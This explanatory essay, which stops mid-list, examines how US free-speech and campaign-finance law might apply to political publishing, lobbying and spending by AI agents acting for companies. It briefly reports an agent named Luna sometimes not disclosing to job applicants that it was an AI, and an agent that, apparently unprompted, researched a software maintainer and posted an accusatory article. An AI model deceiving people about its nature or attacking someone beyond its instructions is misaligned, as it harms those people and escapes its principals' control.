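# Political speech and spending by AI agents acting for corporations

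## What it means for an AI agent to act politically for a company

Companies in the United States take part in politics by buying advertising, publishing opinions, writing to legislators, commenting on proposed regulations and giving money to political committees. Until recently, a person at the company or a consultant it hired chose the words and the targets. AI agents can now do much of this work. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes many actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. The person or company it acts for is its principal. US law on corporate speech, campaign finance and lobbying developed around human speakers and decision-makers. It is unsettled how far that law would protect, limit or fail to cover political activity by a company's agent.

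### What an agent is and what it can do

A language model alone turns text into more text. Developers make it an agent by adding software that supplies information (incoming email, web pages, sales figures), connects the model to tools (a browser, a mail account, a payment card) and keeps notes between steps. The model selects an action, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then selects the next action. This loop can run for hundreds of steps before a person checks the work. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents*, a study of European law, that such systems disrupt rules that assume an AI system affects the world only through a human user. This section uses "agent" in the engineering sense. In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another, and whether any of that law fits software is a separate question.

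An agent can act politically for a company by publishing, lobbying or spending. Publishing covers articles, social media posts, advertisements and conversations with voters. Candidates' campaigns experimented with AI texting in the 2026 midterms, mostly to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Lobbying means contacting officials about laws and rules, and here it includes the written comments that federal agencies must usually invite before they adopt a regulation. Spending means buying advertising space, paying contractors or sending money to a political committee. A single act can belong to two categories. For example, an agent that buys an advertisement both spends and publishes, and different statutes may govern the spending and the publishing.

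The closest documented thing to an automated political campaign is a small project described in *Building a fully automated political ads agency* (Bohrnsen 2026). Free Systems, a newsletter about AI and politics, set up four advertising agencies run by AI models and gave each $100 a week to win subscribers through Instagram. In each agency, a "boss" model read the newsletter's archive, commissioned concepts, divided the budget and launched the advertisements. Other models checked, drew and criticised the advertisements, and an "analyst" model studied the results before the next round. After four weeks the agencies had produced 79 advertisements, at about 14 cents each, and brought in more than 100 subscribers. Meta, which owns Instagram, barred eight of the advertisements for violating its policies.

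People set the goal, the budget and the source material, and they dropped one agency after two weeks because of poor results. The models decided which research to promote, how to phrase the pitch and where to spend the money. The advertisements promoted political research rather than candidates, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an agent can change votes. It does show that an agent can run political advertising, and that about one advertisement in ten may break a rule before anyone at the sponsor notices.

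Other experiments have put agents in charge of whole businesses. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents in real conditions, opened a San Francisco shop called Andon Market in April 2026 under an agent named Luna, which handles hiring, inventory, pricing and suppliers. *Non-human Citizens United?* (2026), an essay on the legal implications by Dept. of It's Thinking, adds that Luna had a corporate card and a $100,000 budget, and that it sometimes failed to tell job applicants it was an AI. Humans still make some decisions, so the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson overstates the case when he speaks of zero human "decision-makers". Andon Labs is the legal employer of the shop's staff, according to Fortune (2026). When Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, humans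 reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (2026).

Agents also do things their principals would not have wanted. In a 2025 trial by the AI company Anthropic, customers talked a shopkeeping agent into giving them discount codes and free goods. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that a later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Those were 2025 systems, and the sums were trivial, but an agent with a political budget could make the same kind of error by issuing a false statement about a legislator or making an illegal payment.

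### A different subject: election spending by AI companies

Companies that make AI, and the people who own and run them, spend heavily on elections themselves. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports, based on federal filings, that super PACs focused on AI had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by November 3, 2026. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend without limit because it makes only independent expenditures, which expressly urge a candidate's election or defeat and are not coordinated with a candidate or party. Some of the money these committees spent came from individuals. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) lists the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the donors to the largest network, Leading the Future, while Anthropic backs its rival, Public First.

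An AI agent acts politically for a company when software, rather than an employee, picks the electoral race or writes the message. The company might be a hospital chain or a trucking firm with no interest in AI policy, so this is a separate subject from political fights over regulating the AI industry.

### Four test cases

Four hypothetical cases, with less human control in some than in others, will serve to test each legal concept.

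In *reviewed drafting*, the agent writes advertisements, articles and letters, and a manager approves every item before it goes out. Most political use of AI so far looks like this. Bohrnsen cites reports that advertisers spent more than $137 million on advertisements containing AI-generated material in the run-up to the 2026 midterms, and notes that consultancies and creative agencies still largely controlled the budgets and the copy. The term applies only if the manager reads the items, since someone who clicks "approve" on a thousand letters in an hour has effectively delegated the work to the agent.

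In the *delegated campaign*, a company gives an agent $5 million and the goal of defeating legislators who back a certain bill. Nobody reviews the races, wording or advertisements it chooses. The company's managers made a political decision when they chose the bill and the side, but a voter may see an attack that no one at the company has read, on a legislator no one there picked. Agents have already published attacks of this kind. Dept. of It's Thinking retells an episode from early 2026 in which a volunteer software maintainer rejected an agent's code. The agent then researched the maintainer's history and posted an article alleging discrimination, by that account without anyone's instruction.

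The *lobbying agent* writes to every legislator and files regulatory comments at scale. Congress has 535 voting members and the state legislatures have more than 7,000, so a human staff would need months to write a letter tailored to each. For an agent this is routine work, similar to the unsolicited emails that Luna sent to neighbouring businesses. The agent may or may not name the company in the letters, and may or may not disclose that they are automated.

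The last case is a *company with no human managers* whose agent can spend its money. No officer or director sets the political goal, so the agent decides whether the company should enter politics and on which side. Andon Market is far from this case because Andon Labs and its founders stand behind the shop. Dept. of It's Thinking argues that an agent could incorporate a company in an afternoon and would then have the freedom that *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) gave companies to make unlimited independent expenditures. The essay moves directly from the paperwork to the constitutional right, but much of the legal difficulty is in showing that one leads to the other.

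### The basic law

The First Amendment forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and the Supreme Court applies the same rule to state and local government. The amendment limits only government. Meta is a private company and was enforcing its own policies when it barred the eight advertisements, so the newsletter had no First Amendment claim against it. An AI developer can likewise forbid customers to use its models for campaigning. But if a statute ordered Meta to take down every political advertisement that an agent wrote, a court would have to test the statute against the Constitution.

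Lawyers distinguish coverage from protection. Coverage concerns whether an activity counts as speech for First Amendment purposes. Much talk does not. Executives who agree to fix prices do so in words, for example, but antitrust law punishes them without any free-speech inquiry. A legislature generally needs only a rational basis to regulate an activity that the First Amendment does not cover. Protection concerns whether the First Amendment blocks a particular law that burdens covered activity. A television advertisement against a senator is covered, yet the Supreme Court has upheld laws that require such advertisements to name their sponsor. So if a court ruled that an agent's output is speech, the government could still regulate it, but would have to justify each rule, and the level of scrutiny would determine how strong the justification must be.

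Under strict scrutiny, a restriction on speech must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The government carries the burden of proof and usually loses. Courts apply this test to limits on independent political spending and to most laws that single out speech for its content. They apply a somewhat looser test, exacting scrutiny, to laws that compel disclosure of political spending or association. The government must show a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important interest. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court added that such laws must also be narrowly tailored, though they need not be the least restrictive means available. If the advertisements are covered speech, a ban on letting agents buy them would probably face strict scrutiny, while a requirement to report what the agent spent would face exacting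 scrutiny and be much more likely to survive.

*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) established the distinction between contributions and independent spending that organises campaign finance law. A contribution is money or anything of value given to a candidate, party or political committee to influence an election. After Watergate, Congress had capped both what a person could contribute to a federal candidate ($1,000 per election) and what a person could spend independently to support or oppose one ($1,000 a year). The Court upheld the cap on contributions and struck down the cap on independent spending. It reasoned that a contribution expresses support without giving the reasons for it, that a larger gift adds little to the message, and that a donor who reaches the limit can still speak in other ways. A cap on spending, by contrast, directly reduces how much a person can say and how many people will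 hear it.

The justices also thought that contributions carried a greater risk of corruption than independent spending. A large contribution may buy a favour from the candidate who receives it. Money spent without consulting the candidate works less well as a bribe and may even harm the candidate. Limits on contributions therefore need only be "closely drawn" to serve a sufficiently important interest, chiefly preventing corruption or its appearance, while limits on independent spending must pass a much stricter test. Justice Byron White would have upheld the spending limits as well, and Chief Justice Warren Burger would have struck down the contribution limits.

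In the delegated campaign, the agent's dealings with candidates therefore matter as much as the amount it spends. If the agent buys $5 million of advertisements against members of Congress without talking to any campaign, and the company's rights extend to what its agent does, Congress could hardly cap that spending. But the agent might instead email a challenger's staff, perhaps without the knowledge of the company's managers, to ask which message would help most, and then buy advertisements to match. Contact that close can amount to coordination. The law would then treat the spending as a contribution to the challenger, and federal law forbids companies to contribute to federal candidates.

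### Four linked questions

Whether a law may restrict what an agent does politically for a company depends on a chain of questions:

1. Is the company a protected speaker?
2. Is the agent's output speech?
3. Is that output, or the spending behind it, the company's own act?
4. Would the particular rule survive the scrutiny that applies to it?

In reviewed drafting, a manager has adopted each text, so it is the company's speech and only the rule itself is open to dispute. In the delegated campaign, nobody at the company chose the words, so it is unclear whether they are speech and whether the company is the speaker. The lobbying agent's letters raise the same doubts. If a company has no human managers, even its standing as a speaker is uncertain, because there may be no people whose views it could be expressing.

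Under the listener-based argument, speech is protected because the audience has a right to receive it, and that right might apply even when the speech has no human author. The speaker-based argument, which bases protection on the person expressing the speech, gives much weaker support for protecting an agent's output. Attribution, which means treating an agent's act, knowledge or intent as that of its principal, can hurt a company as much as it helps. A company that claims its agent's advertisements as its own speech will find it hard to disown them when a regulator asks who failed to report the spending. Even where the Constitution would allow a rule, there may not be one. For instance, a lobbying statute that counts the contacts and hours of human employees could leave an agent's ten thousand letters unreported, and no court would have to decide whether the letters are speech.

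## The corporate right to political speech and the reasons given for it

The Supreme Court has protected companies' political speech since 1978, though it gave that speech less protection in candidate elections between 1990 and 2010. In every case, people at the company had decided what to say, so the justices never had to consider whether their reasons would cover speech that no person wrote or read. Some of those reasons fit such speech much better than others.

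### From *Bellotti* to super PACs

In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a Massachusetts statute that made it a crime for banks and business corporations to spend money to influence a popular vote, unless the question materially affected their own business or property. The statute specified that questions solely about taxing individuals did not qualify for this exception. The bank and several other companies wanted to campaign against a proposed amendment to the state constitution that, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *Bellotti*, would have let the legislature tax high earners at a higher rate. Justice Lewis Powell asked whether the First Amendment protects this sort of speech, rather than whether corporations have the same rights as people, and answered that the speech's worth "does not depend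 upon the identity of its source".

Justice Byron White replied in dissent that states give corporations special advantages to help them make money, and that a state "need not permit its own creation to consume it". Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting separately, thought an artificial person (an entity whose legal existence comes from the state) had only the rights it needed for its chartered business. The majority ruled only on ballot questions, and Powell allowed in a footnote that Congress might be able to show a danger of corruption when companies spend on candidates.

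The Court took up corporate spending on candidate elections in *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990). The Chamber, a nonprofit corporation whose members were mostly businesses, wanted to use its general funds for a newspaper advertisement supporting a candidate for the state legislature. Michigan law made this a felony, and the Court upheld the law 6–3. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that a company's wealth reflects its success in business and has little to do with public support for its political ideas, so a state could act against the "distorting effects" of that wealth on elections. Lawyers call this the antidistortion rationale.

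*McConnell v. FEC* (2003) extended *Austin*'s reasoning to a broader restriction on corporate spending. Congress had banned corporate independent spending in federal elections since 1947, but companies and unions avoided the ban with advertisements that attacked a candidate without telling anyone how to vote. The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 forbade them to fund broadcasts that named a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. The Court upheld this restriction 5–4.

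Seven years later, the Court reversed itself in *Citizens United v. FEC*. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it through video-on-demand during the 2008 primaries. The Court ruled 5–4 in its favor, overruled *Austin* and part of *McConnell*, and held that government may not limit independent political spending by any corporation, for-profit or nonprofit. Justice Anthony Kennedy rejected the antidistortion rationale because it would equally justify silencing newspapers, which are often wealthy companies themselves. He held that independent spending does not give rise to corruption because the spender and the candidate do not coordinate. He also thought that shareholders who objected could protect themselves. Eight justices, however, upheld the rules requiring Citizens United to name itself in its advertisements and report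 its spending.

Companies could already campaign through a political action committee (PAC), a separate fund that takes voluntary donations from executives and shareholders. Kennedy thought this a poor substitute, partly because a PAC needs a treasurer, donor records and detailed regular reports. Fewer than 2,000 of the country's millions of corporations had a PAC. An AI agent could do most of the paperwork cheaply, which weakens this part of his reasoning. It does not affect his other objection, that a PAC is a separate association whose speech is not the company's.

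Two months after *Citizens United*, the federal appeals court in Washington decided *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* (2010). SpeechNow wanted to collect large donations from individuals and spend them only on independent advertising, but federal law capped gifts to a political committee at $5,000 a year. All nine judges agreed that the cap was invalid for such a group. They reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, a gift that pays for it cannot corrupt either. They upheld the registration and reporting rules. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, soon allowed corporations to give to these committees too, and they became known as super PACs. Outside spending on federal elections rose from $144 million in 2008 to more than $4.2 billion in 2024, according to *Undoing Citizens United and Reining In Super PACs*, a report by the Center for American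 Progress, a liberal advocacy group that wants to reverse both rulings. The agent in the delegated campaign could therefore buy its $5 million of advertisements itself or give the money to a super PAC, provided that the company's rights extend to decisions its agent makes.

### Three reasons for the right

Whether they extend that far depends on why companies have the right. One reason, prominent in *Bellotti*, is the listener-based argument that political speech informs the public whoever produces it. If the agent in the delegated campaign publishes an accurate account of a legislator's votes, readers learn as much as they would from an employee's account, and the same is true if the company has no human managers.

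The public-information reason also invites an objection about volume. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in *Citizens United*, argued that if the right rests on the interests of the audience, courts must look at how the speech actually affects the audience. People have limited time to listen, and a company that buys up the airtime before an election may leave them less well informed. An agent that can produce ten thousand versions of a message makes his point harder to dismiss. Kennedy answered that voters can judge for themselves, and he contrasted corporate advertising, which "is public, and all can judge its content and purpose", with private lobbying. That description of advertising fits television better than it fits messages produced by an agent. If each voter receives a different message, no one outside the company sees the whole campaign, and opponents cannot easily answer it.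 The lobbying agent's letters are already private, although *Bellotti* also recognised a corporate right to petition legislatures and agencies.

A second reason is that a corporation is a group of people, who do not lose their rights by acting together. Kennedy called corporations "associations of citizens". Stevens had objected that corporations cannot speak because they are not human. Justice Antonin Scalia answered in a concurrence that a corporation's authorised spokesman "is a human being, who speaks on behalf of the human beings" in the association. In reviewed drafting, the manager who approves each text is still such a spokesman, but the delegated campaign has none. A court might compare the agent to an advertising firm given full discretion, although a firm's employees are people who know what they are saying. In 2024, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt about content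 decisions that a company leaves to AI.

Stevens thought the association reason was weak even for ordinary companies. He questioned who is speaking when a business runs an election advertisement, since customers and employees usually have no say, shareholders are remote from the decision, and officers have a legal duty not to spend company money on their personal causes. The problem is much worse for a company with no human managers. It may still have human shareholders, but none of them has authorised anyone to speak. If software also controls the shares, there is no association of citizens to protect.

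Kennedy's broadest reason was that government may not choose among speakers. He argued that a law silencing one class of speaker is often a disguised way to suppress what that class tends to say, and that it also keeps voters from deciding whom to believe. He also warned against restricting speech "in certain media or by certain speakers" at a time of rapid technological change. If a statute barred companies from using AI agents to place political advertisements but let human consultants place the same ones, the company in the delegated campaign could object that the statute burdened its speech because of how it chose to speak. It would not need to show that the agent itself has rights.

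This reason assumes that the party the law singles out is a speaker, and Kennedy wrote of the "worth, standing, and respect" that speakers lose when government silences them. Those words apply awkwardly to a company with no people in it. The Court has also made exceptions to the rule. It has allowed special limits on speech by students, prisoners, soldiers and civil servants so that public institutions can function, and in *Citizens United* it left open whether Congress may keep foreign nationals out of elections. A lawyer for a company without human managers would therefore do best to rely on what the company's speech offers voters and on the government's duty of neutrality. Scalia's concurrence gives that lawyer some support, since he described the First Amendment as written "in terms of 'speech,' not speakers".

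### Corporate democracy

Massachusetts defended its law in *Bellotti* partly as a protection for shareholders who disagreed with the company's politics. Powell answered that shareholders could decide the matter "through the procedures of corporate democracy". They elect the directors and can seek limits in the corporate charter, and a shareholder who thinks the directors have misused company money can sue. They also chose to buy their shares and can sell them. Kennedy adopted this answer in *Citizens United* and added that the internet had strengthened it by letting shareholders quickly find out what their company spent.

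The corporate law scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Robert Jackson examined that assumption in *Corporate Political Speech: Who Decides?* (2010). They found that corporate law treats political spending like any other business decision. Managers can spend without asking shareholders or getting independent directors' approval, and often without giving investors details. Yet managers have political views and interests of their own, and a political message, unlike a choice of supplier, associates investors with a position. Bebchuk and Jackson proposed that lawmakers give shareholders a vote on political budgets, have independent directors oversee the spending and require companies to disclose it.

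Stevens had made several of the same points in his dissent. Courts rarely second-guess directors under the business judgment rule, which protects decisions made in good faith and with reasonable care. Most households that own shares do so through mutual funds and pension plans, so they cannot easily track or sell a single holding. By the time an investor learns of an objectionable advertisement, the company has already spent the money.

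Defenders of the existing system reply that shareholders delegate nearly everything to directors, including choices about layoffs and charitable gifts that some investors find equally offensive. If lobbying for a lower tax raises profits, it is hard to see why it needs a special vote. Defenders can also cite Kennedy's argument that the ban was a poor way to protect dissenting shareholders, because it applied only before elections and only to some media, and it covered even companies with a single shareholder. Kennedy concluded that lawmakers worried about shareholders should consider remedies other than restricting speech. Bebchuk and Jackson propose remedies of that kind, so although their critique undermines the Court's account of how corporations work, their proposals could be adopted without overturning its ruling.

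The critics have the stronger argument on the facts, because part of the disclosure that Kennedy relied on does not exist. In 2011, Bebchuk, Jackson and eight other law professors petitioned the Securities and Exchange Commission to make public companies disclose their political spending to investors. Starting in 2015, Congress repeatedly used spending bills to stop the commission from finishing such a rule. Companies can also give to nonprofits that do not name their donors.

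AI agents make the assumption even harder to defend. In the delegated campaign, even the directors may not know which legislators the company is attacking, so shareholders can hardly hold them to account for it. However, an agent does keep records, and a board could require it to publish every message and its cost. In a company with no human managers, human shareholders could correct the agent only if they kept some legal power to replace it or shut it down.

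### The ban on corporate contributions

*Citizens United* concerned independent spending, and federal law still forbids corporations to give money to federal candidates. *The Surprising Survival—So Far—of the Corporate Contribution Ban* (Briffault, 2024) traces this ban to the Tillman Act of 1907, passed after revelations that corporations had given more than a million dollars to Theodore Roosevelt's 1904 campaign. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *FEC v. Beaumont* (2003). Twenty-one states have similar laws. In the fourteen years after *Citizens United*, federal appeals courts in six circuits and state supreme courts upheld such bans in at least ten decisions. These include *United States v. Danielczyk* (2012), which upheld the federal ban, and *1A Auto v. Director of the Office of Campaign and Political Finance* (2018), in which the highest court of Massachusetts upheld that state's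 ban.

Those courts applied the looser scrutiny for contributions and relied on *Beaumont*'s arguments that a ban protects dissenting shareholders and stops people from evading the limits on their own gifts by passing money through companies. Briffault doubts that these arguments will last. In 2010 the Supreme Court rejected shareholder protection as a ground for limiting spending, and it has since grown sceptical of rules that exist mainly to stop people evading other rules. For now, if the agent in the delegated campaign sent a candidate even a small sum from company funds, the payment would be illegal, and a claim that it was protected expression would probably fail.

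### *NRSC v. FEC*

The Court took its scepticism further on June 30, 2026, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). By six votes to three, it struck down federal limits on how much a political party could spend in coordination with its own candidates, and overruled the 2001 decision that had upheld them. The limits ran from $65,300 for most House races to about $32 million for a presidential race. Republican committees and two candidates, one of them JD Vance, had brought the challenge, and the government declined to defend the law.

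Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that campaign money can be restricted only to prevent quid pro quo corruption (an official act in exchange for money) or the appearance of it. Reducing a donor's influence, saving money or evening out the contest is not a sufficient reason. A restriction must also be necessary and proportionate to that purpose. The caps were supposed to stop donors from evading the limits on gifts to candidates by routing money through a party. Kavanaugh thought other rules already dealt with this, since the law counts a gift that a donor directs to a candidate through a party as a gift to the candidate, and parties must disclose what they receive and spend. Most states let parties coordinate largely as they like, and no evidence of corruption by that route had emerged there. He wrote that the government cannot meet its burden with "mere conjecture".

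Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, explained how a large donation could reach a candidate through the parties. A donor may give a candidate up to $7,000 across a primary and general election, but may also write a single cheque for $551,300 to a joint committee of the candidate, the national party and 50 state parties. The state parties can pass their shares to the national party, sometimes on the same day, and the national party may now use the money to pay the candidate's bills. None of this requires anyone to give an unlawful instruction. Disclosure would show the size of the cheque but not what the candidate promised in return. Kagan has the stronger account of how the money moves, because Kavanaugh's reply relied largely on an earlier ruling about a different scheme that did involve unlawful instructions.

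The decision gave companies no new freedom to work with campaigns. *NRSC v. FEC*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues, 2026), notes that super PACs still may not coordinate their spending with candidates and that national parties still may not accept corporate contributions. Kavanaugh expressly left the coordination rules for outside groups unchanged.

A law aimed at AI agents would still be subject to the reasoning in *NRSC*. Under that reasoning, Congress could not justify capping what a company spends through an agent by arguing that agents flood voters with messages or give rich companies an unfair advantage, because Congress "may not dictate how much political speech is too much". If Congress cited corruption instead, it would need evidence that agents had arranged favours for money, and there is little evidence of any kind about a technology this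 new. The case would be weaker still if some states had left agents unregulated and seen no scandal. Courts would also ask why reporting requirements and existing bribery law were not enough.

*NRSC* concerned limits on campaign money, so it does not decide whether every AI rule is valid. A law against impersonating voters or lying about polling places serves a different purpose. Hawaii and Montana have pursued another approach, which is to deny companies the power to spend on elections.

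### Siebecker's argument that AI and *Citizens United* are incompatible

Michael Siebecker, a law professor at the University of Denver, argued in 2022 that the growing role of AI in companies gives courts a reason to reconsider the corporate right to political speech. His argument has several premises that need separate answers.

He begins with the claim that *Citizens United* gave corporations essentially the same political speech rights as human beings. This is nearly true of independent spending, but companies still may not contribute to federal candidates. A defender of the ruling would add that the Court protected political speech because such speech is valuable to voters and because the Court distrusted government, and that it did not need to decide that companies are like people.

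His next premise is that AI is taking over corporate decisions, including what a company says in politics and to whom, and that software may eventually own and run companies without human oversight. AI agents have improved quickly since 2022, and the delegated campaign is now technically feasible. But companies without any people remain rare or hypothetical. Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, and even Andon Market has people behind it. When a company delegates its campaign, people have also chosen to do so, and its managers can take the work back.

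Siebecker also contends that companies can use data mining and prediction to manipulate voters for profit. He cites the fake social media personas of the 2016 election in a later summary of his work for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, and adds that the law generally does not require companies to disclose political spending. This overstates the secrecy, since companies must report independent expenditures to the FEC, though their gifts to nonprofit groups often stay hidden. The better answer is that he is objecting to a tactic, which a human consultant with the same data could also use. A legislature can punish fraud by an AI agent or a consultant without reducing the rights of companies that use neither. This answer is less convincing if agents make individually tailored persuasion cheap enough to become the normal form of campaigning.

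From these premises he infers that equal speech rights for companies would surrender politics to algorithms and so end human sovereignty. Kennedy answered a similar fear about corporate money by writing that paying to persuade voters "presupposes that the people have the ultimate influence over elected officials". His answer could also apply to software that writes advertisements, since it still cannot vote. Siebecker could respond with *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), in which a federal court upheld the ban on election spending by foreign citizens living temporarily in the United States. Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote for the court that a political community may reserve self-government to its own members, and the Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion in 2012. A legislature could argue that if it may bar people who live in the country and can speak for themselves from spending on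 its elections, it may also bar a company with no people in it. *Bluman* would not help against a company whose citizen managers and shareholders use an agent as a tool.

Siebecker concludes that courts should curtail corporate political rights, at least to some extent. That remedy is too broad, because a trucking firm whose manager approves every advertisement would lose protection on account of other firms that had stopped reading theirs. A rule that made protection depend on human control would fit his concern better, although regulators would have to find out who had really read what. In later work, *Democracy, Discourse, and the Artificially Intelligent Corporation*, Siebecker (2024) instead proposes to reinterpret directors' legal duties so that companies must take account of what shareholders and others affected by their decisions want. In the blog summary, he suggests that AI could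 help companies learn what those people want. A legislature could adopt many of these changes without the Supreme Court having to overrule any precedent, but they would do little about a company that has no directors.

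## Whether words that no human chose are protected speech

When an AI agent publishes a political attack that nobody at the company has read, the company has no human spokesman of the kind that Justice Scalia relied on in *Citizens United*. A legislature that wanted to restrict these messages could argue that they are not speech in the constitutional sense at all. This is the speaker-based argument in its strictest form, and it has three premises:

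1. The First Amendment covers words only if they come from a human expressive choice, meaning a decision by one or more people about what to communicate.
2. An AI agent's own selection of words is not such a choice.
3. An agent can work from an instruction so general that no person has decided what a given message will communicate.

If all three are true, the First Amendment does not cover some of what agents publish, and a legislature needs only a rational basis to restrict it. The argument does not apply to a text that a manager has read and approved, even if software wrote every word.

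### Whether speech needs a human behind it

Past cases give some support to the idea that speech requires a human choice. Kate Crawford, who studies technology and society at the University of Southern California, points out in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the landmark free-speech decisions concerned people who chose to say particular things, and that even the corporate cases involved companies carrying out human decisions. Her description is accurate, but no other kind of speaker had come before the courts, so the pattern does not show that judges considered human choice essential.

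In two cases about symbolic conduct, *Spence v. Washington* (1974) on displaying a flag and *Texas v. Johnson* (1989) on burning one, the Supreme Court asked whether the person intended to convey a message that others were likely to understand. The plaintiff in a recent chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, relied on *Johnson* and argued that a language model has no intentions, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The company replied that its chatbots produced "pure speech", so the court did not need to look for an intended message. The company had a point, since courts generally use the intent test to decide whether an act counts as expression and rarely need it for words. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about a Boston parade, the Supreme Court added that a speaker need not have a clear message,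 because that requirement would exclude Jackson Pollock's abstract paintings, although Pollock and the parade's organisers were people making choices.

*Siri-ously 2.0* (2017), by the law professors Toni Massaro, Helen Norton and Margot Kaminski, argues that the usual justifications for free speech mostly apply even without a human speaker. If free speech serves democracy or the search for truth, an audience can benefit from words whatever their origin. If it exists because governments abuse the power to censor, they can abuse that power over software too. Individual autonomy is the justification that best supports requiring a human speaker, but listeners have autonomy as well. Existing theory therefore tends to support covering AI output, although the paper says courts could still allow rules that protect listeners from harm. Some scholars want courts to protect only words that a human chose,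 but the Supreme Court has not adopted that limit.

The view that the agent itself does the choosing has less support. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (Brown, 2026) reviews the debate. Tim Wu, a law professor, regards such software as a tool that carries other people's communications. James Garvey objects that people, too, often speak from unconscious emotion without reflecting on what they say. Brown answers that people can at least endorse or reject their own words afterwards, and that AI systems probably cannot. The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a language model cannot even make an assertion, because no sanction can be bad for it.

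This dispute matters little in practice for most companies, because in court they would claim their own rights, not the agent's. A trucking firm would have trouble with the third premise, because it would have to identify a person who made an expressive choice. The Supreme Court nearly addressed that problem in 2024.

### Justice Barrett's question in *Moody*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged both laws as a whole. All nine justices agreed to send the cases back to the lower courts, which had not considered the full range of services that the laws affected. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion nonetheless gave the lower courts guidance. She wrote that Facebook and YouTube engage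 in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts according to their own standards, and that Texas may not interfere merely because it prefers a different mix. In a footnote, she said the opinion did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online.

Barrett joined that opinion and wrote separately about how a platform makes its choices. She imagined people at a platform who decide to remove posts promoting a particular candidate and build an algorithm to find and delete them. She wrote that the First Amendment protects their judgment, even if the algorithm deletes most of the posts without a person's involvement. She then imagined owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it only to remove whatever is "hateful". If a language model decides what is hateful, she asked, "has a human being with First Amendment rights made an inherently expressive"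 choice? She did not answer, but she suggested that technology might weaken the connection between what a platform does and people's right to decide which ideas deserve expression.

In Barrett's examples, protection depended on who decided what the standard meant, not on whether a person checked each deletion. A company could therefore automate a great deal without losing protection, provided that people had made that decision beforehand.

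Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, similarly noted that even the developers of AI systems may not understand why their models decide as they do, and asked whether such decisions are "equally expressive" as human ones. Four justices have thus questioned whether decisions delegated to AI are expressive, though none has said that they are not.

Peters, in *Machine Manipulation*, a student article on social media, answers the question that Barrett left open. He argues that a platform that delegates editorial decisions to AI gives up the control that the First Amendment exists to protect. But a content filter only removes other people's posts, so the platform can claim only the selection as its own expression. An agent that writes political messages produces sentences about a legislator, which look like speech to anyone who reads them. A court could find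 *Moody* instructive about human control and still hesitate to treat a political article like the removal of a post.

### *Garcia* and later rulings

In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida, Anne Conway, applied Barrett's question to text that a model had written. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after her teenage son killed himself, alleging that the company's chatbots, which play fictional characters, had contributed to his death. The company and its co-defendant Google asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbots' output was speech that users had a right to receive.

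Conway ruled that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment rights, but that it first had to show that the chatbots' output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video games and social media, which courts do protect. She replied that it had to explain why those media count as speech and how chatbots resemble them in that respect. The defendants, she wrote, had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She was "not prepared" to hold that such words were speech "at this stage", and she let most of the claims proceed.

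Judge Conway did not hold that AI output falls outside the First Amendment. Character.AI could have raised the issue again after the parties gathered evidence, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. FIRE, a free-speech group, urged an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) and argued that Conway was wrong to rely on Barrett's concurrence. *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (Navaroli, 2026) reports that the parties settled out of court, so no appeal resolved the question. Character.AI has since gone bankrupt, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

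Goldman sharply criticizes the ruling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that stringing words together is speech by definition, and that Conway should have asked who was speaking. He also thinks the defendants weakened their case by relying on listeners' rights instead of claiming their own right to publish. His second criticism is more persuasive than his first. The two sides dispute whether words count as speech when nobody chose them, so a definition cannot settle the question. But the defendants' approach does limit what a court can learn from *Garcia* about political advertising, because a company that buys an advertisement presents the message to the public as its own, while Character Technologies avoided saying whose words its chatbots produced.

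Other courts have faced related questions and reached results that are hard to reconcile:

- Two days before *Garcia*, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit over false statements by ChatGPT. It applied the constitutional rules that protect publishers in such cases without first asking whether the output was speech.
- In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content. The man who brought the case had used AI to make a parody video of Kamala Harris, and he was plainly the speaker.
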